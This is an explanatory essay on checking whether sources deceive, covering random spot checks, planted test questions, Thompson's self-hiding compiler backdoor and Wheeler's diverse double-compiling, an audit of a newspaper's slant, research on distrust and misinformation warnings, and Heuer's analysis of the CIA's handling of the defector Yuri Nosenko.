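To spot-check a source, the checker lists all its reports from a given period, picks some at random, and compares each with a record that the source does not keep. The checker has to choose after the source has made its reports, so that the source can't take special care with the ones the checker will pick.

Suppose 60 randomly chosen reports all turn out to be true. If 5% of the source's reports were false, the chance of finding none in 60 would be

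0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%

If a checker finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a rough upper limit on the source's error rate, with 95% confidence. For example, 60 checks without an error put the limit at about 5%.

An error rate below 5% sounds reassuring, but a deceiver may need to lie only rarely. If one report in 200 is a lie, the chance of 60 clean checks is

0.995⁶⁰ = 74%

The liar passes 60 checks about three times out of four. The checker would need about 600 checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. These figures assume that a check always exposes a lie. If a check exposes a lie only half the time, the liar passes 60 checks 86% of the time.

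Choosing the right reports to check helps far more than checking more of them. Suppose the source makes 2,000 reports a year, 10 of them are lies, and all 10 are among the 100 reports where lying would make it money.

| Reports checked | Chance of missing every lie |
|---|---|
| 60 chosen from all 2,000 | 74% |
| 20 chosen from the 100 | 10% |
| 40 chosen from the 100 | 0.4% |
| 60 chosen from the 100 | about 1 in 20,000 |

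Twenty checks among the 100 claims the source may have a motive to lie about are better than several hundred spread over everything. The checker still has to choose those twenty at random, and should check a few of the other claims in case the guess about motives was wrong. These extra checks also help distinguish lies from honest mistakes, which are likely to be spread more evenly and to hurt the source about as often as they help it.

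To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the checker has to allow for having picked so many suspicious reports. If 4 of the 40 are false, that suggests about 10 of the 100 are false, or only 0.5% of all 2,000.

Spot checks work only on reports that can be compared with an outside record. A deceptive source who knows this will lie about private conversations and things nobody else saw. It therefore helps to note which reports nobody could check, particularly if the source would gain by lying about them. Honest people have private conversations too, so such reports are not evidence of deceit, but a good record on spot checks is poor evidence that they are true.

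### Asking what one already knows

A person can test a source by asking it a question whose answer they already know, rather than waiting for it to say something checkable. For instance, someone who employs a translator can slip in passages that another translator has already translated. A homeowner who has a surveyor's report can ask a roofer what the roof needs without mentioning the report.

The source must not be able to tell which questions are tests, and the tests must be questions it would be tempted to lie about. Asking a roofer how many tiles a roof has doesn't test his honesty, because he has little reason to lie about the number. A dishonest roofer is tempted to recommend a new roof when the old one is sound, so the homeowner should ask him about a roof the homeowner already knows is sound.

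Suppose a dishonest translator distorts 40% of the passages that matter to a client. If the client plants ten test passages of the same kind, the chance of catching him is over 99%. If he has a 50% chance of recognising each test, and translates the ones he recognises honestly, the chance of catching him falls to 89%. If he recognises them all, he passes every time, and the client will trust him more than before.

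A planted question can test a source only on subjects where the person asking already knows the truth, and the source may be lying about something else. The agents of the Double-Cross System would probably have passed most such tests, because only questions about the imaginary divisions would have exposed them, and the Germans did not know the answers to those.

Planting questions is also a small deception. A bank can reasonably test its tellers this way, but a friend who finds out he has been tested may end the friendship.

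### A compiler that hides its own corruption

All these checks need some answers that the checker already has or can get from a record. When there are none, the checker may still be able to get the result by a second route and compare the two. Computer scientists have worked out precisely how far one has to trust the second route.

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates the source code into a binary, the string of ones and zeros that the computer runs. Hardly anyone can read a binary of any size, so people who want to know whether a program is safe usually read its source code and trust the compiler to translate it faithfully.

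*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows how this trust can go wrong. In this Turing Award lecture, Thompson described altering a compiler so that it added a secret password of his own whenever it translated the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler put both alterations into the new compiler whenever it translated its own source code. He could then delete them from the source code. People could read every line and find nothing wrong, but a new compiler they built from that code would still contain both alterations.

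Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The altered compiler never left Bell Labs, but Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson used it against another group there, who never detected it.

Rebuilding the compiler with itself does not help, for the same reason as in Roxanne's case. An untampered compiler and Thompson's compiler each produce an exact copy of themselves from the source code, so an exact copy is equally likely from either, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

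### Wheeler's two compilations

Wheeler's answer is to use a second compiler, a method he calls diverse double-compiling and credits to a 1998 idea of Henry Spencer's. The checker has the suspect compiler, A, the second compiler, T, and the source code that A supposedly came from.

1. Use A to compile its own source code, and confirm that the result is identical to A. This shows only that the process is repeatable. If it isn't, the later comparison will mean nothing.
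2. Use T to compile A's source code. The result is a new compiler, B. As a string of ones and zeros, B looks quite different from A, because T has its own way of translating. But if T did its job, B *behaves* as A's source code says it should.
3. Use B to compile A's source code again. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A contains only what its source code specifies, A and B are two versions of the same program and must give the same output when they compile the same thing, so C will be identical to A. If A contains anything else, C will not contain it, and the two will differ. The checker never runs A in steps 2 and 3, so A cannot interfere with them.

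It may help to imagine a handbook that explains exactly how to write out documents. A clerk you distrust wrote out your copy, supposedly by the handbook's own rules. You give the text to a foreigner with terrible handwriting, who uses it to train a new clerk. If the new clerk writes out the handbook by its rules, the copy should match yours to the last comma, however bad the foreigner's handwriting was.

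Wheeler calls T the "trusted" compiler, but he assumes only that T does not contain hidden code that would affect this compilation *in the same way* as hidden code in A. T may be slow or even malicious. If T secretly adds a password to banking software, that does not affect this check. If T was corrupted to miscompile A's source code in a different way, the results will not match, and the checker will at least know that something is wrong.

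The method also requires that T understand the programming language as A's source code uses it. The compilation must give the same output each time, so the output cannot depend on anything like the time of day. The checker also needs a trustworthy way to obtain A and its source code, and a trustworthy computer for the comparison. If A and C differ, the cause may be a hidden attack or a failure to meet one of these requirements. If they match, the checker has learned only that A contains nothing that its source code does not. Somebody still has to read the source code, which might itself contain an attack.

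Wheeler suggests several ways to make it unlikely that both compilers have the same corruption. T could come from different programmers or run on a different kind of machine. It could also be older than A, since it is hard to plant an attack on a program that doesn't exist yet. But an old compiler should come from protected original disks, because someone could have tampered with a copy on the internet. Wheeler's later dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), gives a formal proof that the method works if its assumptions hold. He also demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one he had deliberately corrupted. An attacker would have to corrupt both the original compiler and every check anyone makes of it to escape detection.

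The assumption is easy to break by accident. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that if both routes use the same corrupted tool after the compilers have finished, the tool changes both outputs in the same way, so comparing them doesn't reveal the corruption.

Programmers now use a related check on ordinary software. They make sure that anyone who builds a program from the same source code gets an identical file, so strangers can compare results without trusting each other. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes how the developers of Bitcoin's main program adopted this practice in 2011, so that users could be sure nobody had altered it to steal their money. The developers of the Tor Browser, which people use to hide their identity online,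 did the same two years later.

### Second opinions from people

Wheeler's most useful point is that a second source does not need to be honest in general. A saver who suspects her accountant can show her bank records to a rival accountant. The rival may overcharge her, but has no reason to hide any theft by the first and may be delighted to find it. She should worry more about a pleasant colleague from the same firm, who might have a reason to hide it.

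She should also keep the suspect out of the second route, as Wheeler does with A, by getting the records from the bank herself. If her accountant supplies them, both accountants will be working from the same forgery. Old records are useful for the same reason as old compilers. A letter written before anyone had a motive to lie is better evidence than one written afterwards, provided it really is that old.

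The exact comparison works less well for people. Two honest witnesses to a car crash will describe it differently, and if their accounts match word for word, they have probably rehearsed. There is also no source code that sets out in full what an honest person would say. Exact matching does work for things like account balances, dates and serial numbers, which should be the same whoever reports them.

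People can also change. An accountant who passes a check in March may start stealing in April, whereas a binary that passes Wheeler's test does not change. Unlike compilers, people can collude. A rival accountant could keep quiet in return for a share of the money. So a match between two people is good evidence if they had no opportunity or reason to collude, but it falls well short of the near-proof that Wheeler's test can offer.

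### An audit of the local newspaper

The newcomer who filled her notebook with 100 "correct" reports can now run a better check. Suppose a property developer owns her town's newspaper. It printed 2,000 local stories last year, 100 of them about his building projects. She wants to know whether the paper is careless in general, and whether it slants the news in his favour.

She is a nurse, so she begins with the newspaper's stories about her hospital. Of eight, seven were accurate and one got the visiting hours wrong. She also sat at the back of three council meetings without telling anyone, and the newspaper reported them fairly. This is mildly encouraging, but none of these stories concerned the owner. The newspaper's few dated predictions, such as when a road would reopen, mostly came from the council, so she doesn't count them for or against the newspaper.

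Next she randomly picks 20 of the 1,900 ordinary stories and 40 of the 100 about the owner's projects. She compares them with council minutes, court lists and the land registry. Each check takes about 20 minutes, so all 60 take her about 20 hours.

Before looking anything up, she writes down what she expects. She thinks an honest newspaper would get about 5% of the stories about its owner wrong, and half of those mistakes would favour him. She thinks a slanted one would get 20% wrong, with 90% of the mistakes in his favour. She puts the chance that her newspaper is slanted at 10%.

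One of the 20 ordinary stories is wrong. This suggests an error rate of around 5%, though with so few checks the true rate could be from under 1% to about 25%. Four of the 40 stories about the owner's projects are wrong, and all four mistakes favour him.

The number of mistakes is slightly reassuring. She expected two from an honest newspaper and eight from a slanted one, and four is about half as likely from a slanted newspaper as from an honest one. But all four favour the owner, which is about ten times as likely if the newspaper is slanted. Together, the number and direction of the mistakes give a likelihood ratio of about 5.5, which raises the chance that the newspaper is slanted from 10% to 38%.

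So far she has checked only what the newspaper printed. If it leaves out bad news about its owner, every story could be true and she would find nothing wrong. To look for omissions, she has to start from a list that the newspaper did not make. She goes through the council's minutes and finds that it approved six of the owner's planning applications and refused six. The newspaper reported five of the approvals but only two of the refusals.

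Perhaps the newspaper omits refusals because they are less interesting, since nothing gets built. To check, she looks up 20 decisions about other builders. The newspaper reported 12 of them, and it reported refusals as often as approvals. So she assumes that an honest newspaper would report 60% of either kind, while a slanted one would report 90% of the approvals its owner receives and 30% of the refusals. The omissions are then about 4.5 times as likely if the newspaper is slanted as if it is honest, which raises the chance of slant to 73%.

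A residents' group that hates the developer publishes an angry, exaggerated newsletter that reports every refusal he receives. She wouldn't rely on its account of his character. But the group has no reason to hide his defeats, so she could have used the newsletter to find which dates to look up in the minutes.

The council's minutes could also be wrong. The newspaper doesn't write them, but if the council's leader were the developer's business partner, the minutes and the newspaper might leave out the same things. For an important decision, such as whether to buy a house next to one of the developer's sites, a reader can consult the land registry or walk over and look.

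A 73% chance is not proof, and the figure depends on the expectations she wrote down. She could check the other 60 stories about the owner's projects, but she already knows enough to change how she reads. She can keep using the newspaper for school fairs and court cases, and read the minutes first when it reports on its owner's buildings. If she repeats the audit next year, she should draw new stories and not tell the editor which ones.

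## Whether more suspicion helps

The newspaper audit took about 20 hours, and nobody could check every source that way. Being more suspicious of everyone would take much less time, but a suspicious person may just believe less of everything without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. Believing less is easy to mistake for better judgment, because anyone who believes less will catch more lies.

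In Bond and DePaulo's experiments, listeners believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies. Suppose a warning makes them ten percentage points less likely to believe either. They would then catch 57% of lies instead of 47%, but believe only 51% of truths. If half of the statements are lies, their accuracy stays at 54%. If nine in ten statements are true, it falls from 59.6% to 51.6%.

According to Levine, experiments find that suspicion makes people better at recognizing lies but worse at recognizing truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

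### Squinting at liars

In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) made some participants distrustful without mentioning lies, by asking them to narrow their eyes while they watched videos. They asked others to open their eyes wide. In a small pilot study, people who squinted at photographs of strangers had trusted the strangers less.

In the first experiment, 93 students watched eight people, half of them guilty, deny stealing $100. In the second, 54 students each watched one silent clip of someone describing a film, truthfully or not. Some of these students had no instructions about their own eyes. The students rated how deceptive each speaker seemed, from 1 to 7.

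| Experiment and instruction | Average rating of liars | Average rating of truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|
| First, squinting | 3.27 | 4.15 |
| First, eyes wide | 4.22 | 3.27 |
| Second, squinting | 3.19 | 5.31 |
| Second, eyes wide | 3.05 | 2.89 |
| Second, no instruction | 3.86 | 3.63 |

The students who squinted got it backwards both times. Stel and colleagues think that distrust leads people to deliberate, and that they then rely on mistaken ideas about liars, such as that liars look away.

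Levine doubts this. Looking for useless signs should make people no better than guessing, but it should not make them consistently wrong. In most research, people rate liars as more deceptive than truth-tellers by about 0.4 standard deviations. The squinting students in the second experiment were wrong by about two standard deviations. Levine says mistaken ideas could not cause so large an error unless the people in the videos were very unusual. But unusual speakers can't be the whole explanation, because the wide-eyed students in the first experiment judged the same eight people correctly.

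Stel and van Dijk (2021) reply in *Response* that Levine's evidence concerns suspicion (uncertainty about someone's motives) rather than distrust (expecting the worst). They add that one of the mistaken ideas is the reverse of the truth, since liars tend to move their hands less, and that the mistaken ideas explained only part of the effect.

The second experiment had only about nine students in each group and four clips in all, so I wouldn't conclude from it that distrust makes people do worse than guessing. But neither experiment gives any reason to think distrust helps.

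Being generally distrustful may not even make people less likely to believe what they are told. Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, 2025) ran three studies with about 680 people. They measured how far each person trusted others, and later asked them to judge whether doubtful statements were true, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature". In the second study the statements supposedly came from other participants, and in the third from witnesses in court. Distrustful people said that others lie more often, but they were no more likely to call a particular statement false. In the first study, the odds ratio between willingness to trust and judging a statement true was 0.98, where 1 means no relationship.

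These were brief statements from strangers, with nothing at stake, so the result may not apply to someone deciding whether to trust an accountant. Bertram and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which trusting people did believe more of what they heard but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths. This contradicts an earlier finding that trusting people are better at it.

### Warnings about false news

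Public campaigns against misinformation also try to make people more careful. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested three common methods on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong: fact-checks, tips on judging news, and news coverage of misinformation. The methods reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of accurate information.

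The effect of training depends on what it teaches. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* (2024) compares general training in judging news with training in judging health news. The general training also worked on cancer news, but the health training made people suspicious of accurate stories. The people who were most misinformed about cancer benefited most from these brief lessons. The researchers recommend adding tips on what to trust.

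Training can improve people's judgment and still leave them making more mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that people believe 70% of true stories and 40% of false ones before training, and 65% and 30% after it. They are now better at telling the two apart, since a story they believe is more likely to be true. But if 900 of every 1,000 stories they see are true, they reject 10 more false stories and 45 more true ones. The training does more good than harm only if believing a false story is more than 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting a true one. A trial that shows people equal numbers of true and false stories will make the same training look much better.

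### The wrong plans

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who studied how people fall for deception, doubted that telling analysts to be more alert would help much. A magician's audience is very alert, and the magician uses this to control where they look. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), Heuer argues that people who become sceptical of all the evidence have to rely more on what they already thought. They will then dismiss whatever doesn't fit. Most military deceptions are designed to confirm what the enemy already believes, so the evidence they dismiss will often be true.

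He cites ten cases, collected by the researcher Barton Whaley, in which an army learned of its enemy's detailed plans before an attack. The armies believed all five fake plans and dismissed four of the five real ones as fakes. Ten cases are very few, but the armies were right only once, and guessing at random would be right about half the time. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence likewise judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably cover for an Egyptian attack.

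Heuer thinks deception is an attractive explanation because it is orderly, attributing events to a plan rather than to accidents and blunders. Detecting it also makes a person look clever. Once someone has assumed deception, they can make almost any evidence fit, and the idea becomes "almost immune to disconfirmation".

Probability theory does not allow an interrogator to become more suspicious of a defector both when he contradicts himself and when his story is consistent. If the interrogator's suspicion would rise either way, questioning cannot help him distinguish false defectors from real ones. Suppose 60% of false defectors contradict themselves under questioning, and 40% of real ones do. A contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the defector being false, and a consistent story has a ratio of 40/60, or two thirds. A contradiction should therefore make the interrogator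 more suspicious, and a consistent story should make him less so. If he believes instead that false defectors are so well rehearsed that they contradict themselves less often than real ones, he must count a contradiction in the defector's favour.

Likewise, finding no trace of deceit can be a sign of deceit only if finding one would have been a sign of honesty.

### Yuri Nosenko

The CIA made this mistake with Yuri Nosenko, a middle-ranking officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and his freedom was at stake. In June 1962, in Geneva, Nosenko offered to work for the Americans. He came back in January 1964 and said he wanted to defect at once. He also said that he had been in charge of the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had killed President Kennedy two months earlier, and that the KGB had nothing to do with Oswald.

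Heuer's originally secret 1987 study, *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, describes what followed. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had told the CIA that there was a Soviet agent high up in American intelligence, and predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. Nosenko seemed to be that person. In April 1964 the CIA locked Nosenko up and began a hostile interrogation. It held him for more than four years, much of the time in a specially built cell. Tennent Bagley, a senior officer in the division that ran Soviet operations, set out the case against him in an 835-page report.

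In October 1967 the CIA gave the case to a security officer, Bruce Solie, who questioned Nosenko in a friendly way for nine months and concluded that he was genuine. The agency released Nosenko and in 1969 hired him as a consultant. Its director, Richard Helms, gave Solie a medal for clearing Nosenko about four years after giving Bagley one for exposing him.

### How officers reached opposite verdicts

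Heuer found that the officers disagreed partly because they used different methods, which led them to look at different evidence.

Some CIA officers reasoned from the KGB's motive. Soviet agents had risen high in the British and West German intelligence services, so it was reasonable to fear that the CIA had one too, and that the KGB would want to protect him. When Nosenko said that the KGB had caught an important American spy by watching the post, these officers took it as an attempt to hide the real traitor. But a motive shows only what somebody might have done. Most people have a motive and an opportunity to cheat on their taxes, but many don't.

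Bagley's report relied mainly on anomalies, such as the three different dates Nosenko gave for joining the KGB. He had lied, partly to hide that he had failed an exam in Marxism-Leninism, and the interrogators treated his admissions as further proof against him. Heuer points out that a KGB officer with a prepared cover story would at least have known the date he was supposed to have joined. Other anomalies were the CIA's fault. Nosenko had described an American sergeant as a code machine repairman, but a poor translation turned this into "mechanic". When Nosenko corrected the error, his questioners accused him of changing his story.

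Officers were also so sure Nosenko was false that they suspected any source who supported him, and in the end they distrusted about a dozen. One was Yuri Loginov, a Soviet spy who had volunteered to help the CIA. The agency had him arrested in South Africa. Although he begged not to go back, it later encouraged an exchange that returned him to the KGB, and he may have been executed.

Solie asked how much Nosenko's information had harmed the Soviet Union. Nosenko had told the Americans where to find microphones in their Moscow embassy, and they dug 52 out of the walls. He also gave leads to some 238 Americans the KGB had taken an interest in. Solie thought the KGB would never give so much away. In Heuer's view this reasoning led Solie to the right answer, but it isn't safe in general, because a deceiver may give up almost anything for a big enough gain. The British, for example, gave the Germans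 a great deal of true information through their double agents. Some of those who believed in the plot argued that the more the KGB sacrificed, the more important its hidden agent must be.

Heuer's fifth method is to write down what the theory of a plot predicts and check whether it happens. Nobody did this formally, but the theory would have done badly. Nosenko never confessed to working for the KGB or tried to discredit Golitsyn, a long search found no highly placed traitor, and several of Nosenko's leads exposed valuable Soviet agents.

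Heuer believed in the plot in 1965, and changed his mind partly because such expectations kept failing. He still thought it had been right to investigate, but that it was a mistake to stop questioning the theory. Bagley never gave up the theory. In a reply to Michael Clark's online transcription of Heuer's study, another forum member quotes a later book in which Bagley asks why Nosenko brought a KGB travel document to Geneva that named him as a lieutenant colonel, when he later admitted he was only a captain. Heuer concedes that some anomalies remain, especially in what Nosenko said about Oswald. But later defectors and agents reported no sign of so large a plot, and it is hard to see how the KGB could have hidden it from all of them.

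The affair may also have made the CIA too trusting. An introduction to Heuer's study suggests that clearing Nosenko helped make the agency reluctant for years to suspect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who really was working for the Soviets.

### Suspicion with a checklist

Heuer's remedy was to have analysts consider several explanations at once and ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between them. He and Randolph Pherson later published four checklists for detecting deception, with 18 questions in all. Western University's *AI and Disinformation* names the four checklists, and a saver can apply each one to their accountant.

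| Checklist | What it covers | A question about the accountant |
|---|---|---|
| MOM | Motive, opportunity and means | Can he move money without anyone else's approval? |
| POP | Past opposition practices | How do dishonest accountants usually steal from clients? |
| MOSES | Manipulability of sources | Do the bank's statements pass through his hands? |
| EVE | Evaluation of evidence | Do the bank's own figures match his? |

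These questions can also clear a suspect if people ask all of them. Nosenko's accusers relied on a supposed motive and a long list of anomalies. If they had given as much weight to the KGB's past practice, they would have found no good precedent for it sending one of its own staff officers as a false defector.

The Western University article tries the checklists on a story about a scientist who never manages to work out a magician's trick. A reply from Gemini, an AI system, described the story as possibly true and attributed it to a friend of the physicist Richard Feynman, but gave no link. That was a reason to look for the friend's own account, in which Feynman works out the tricks every time.

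The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) adds that analysts should judge a source and its information separately, because an excellent source may be passing on fourth-hand information and a poor one may have something important. The agency warns that rating all of a source's reports excellent, or all poor, can lead to an intelligence failure.

There is little direct evidence that such checklists work. Speakers at a National Academies workshop on behavioural techniques for intelligence work noted that none of the techniques they discussed had been carefully evaluated in the field. Nobody seems to have published a trial showing that analysts who use these four lists catch more deceptions without accusing more honest sources.

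The indirect evidence is better. Knowing how a particular deception works probably helps more than knowing that a subject is full of falsehoods. In experiments described earlier, people judged lies far more accurately when they knew about the situation or the speaker's incentives, and many of the Dutch people who escaped a fraud had recognised it from what they knew about frauds. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) cites research in which warning people about the tendency to keep relying on a retracted report worked better than a general warning that reports may be wrong, though neither warning removed the effect. But the health-news training was specific too, and it backfired.

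### Declining to be convinced

Sometimes a person can't check a claim and has only a persuasive argument for it. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote about biased news sources, discusses this in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He used to read eccentric theories of ancient history and find them convincing. Then he would read a rebuttal and be convinced by that, and then by the author's reply. Reading several such authors finally helped. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong.

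He concluded that in a field he knew little about, being convinced told him almost nothing. To use invented numbers, suppose one in 100 such theories is true, and he would find 90% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones convincing. Being convinced should then raise his estimate that a theory is true from 1% to only 1.1%. He can therefore be right not to believe an argument even if he can't find anything wrong with it.

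Alexander doesn't recommend ignoring arguments on every subject, and he trusts his own reasoning on most. The obvious drawback of ignoring them is that some surprising theories are true, and somebody has to take them seriously. It can also protect a deceiver. Suppose a fund manager fakes steady profits, and a mathematician tells a saver that those profits are impossible. She can't follow the proof, so she ignores it and loses her savings.

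The investor could act on the mathematician's warning without believing it, by looking for a part she can check without the mathematics. For example, she might ask the bank that supposedly holds the fund's assets whether it does. She should also be just as wary of the argument that persuaded her to invest.

### When a check is worth paying for

How suspicious she needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose she has £50,000 with an adviser and would lose all of it if he is a fraud. She could move to another adviser, which would cost £1,500, or first pay £200 for a check that catches 80% of frauds but wrongly fails 5% of honest advisers, and move only if he fails it. The table gives the average cost of each choice.

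| Chance that he is a fraud | Trust him | Check him | Leave at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £100 | £297 | £1,500 |
| 2% | £1,000 | £498 | £1,500 |
| 20% | £10,000 | £2,500 | £1,500 |

If there is a 2% chance that he is a fraud, for example, trusting him has an expected cost of £1,000 (2% of £50,000). Checking him has an expected cost of £498, made up of the £200 fee, £200 for the frauds that the check would miss, and £98 for the chance that he fails the check and she has to move.

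With these figures, checking is the cheapest choice when the chance of fraud is between about 0.7% and 11%, so she may be right to pay for a check even if he is almost certainly honest. Below that range she should trust him. Above it she should leave without waiting for proof, even if he is probably honest.

The quality of the check matters as much as her suspicion. If a skilled fraud can prepare for the check, and it catches only 5% of frauds, then at a 2% chance of fraud checking him would cost her £1,225 on average, more than trusting him would. The amount at stake matters too. With only £5,000 invested and the original check, trusting him would cost £100 on average and checking him about £318, so she would do better to keep the £200.
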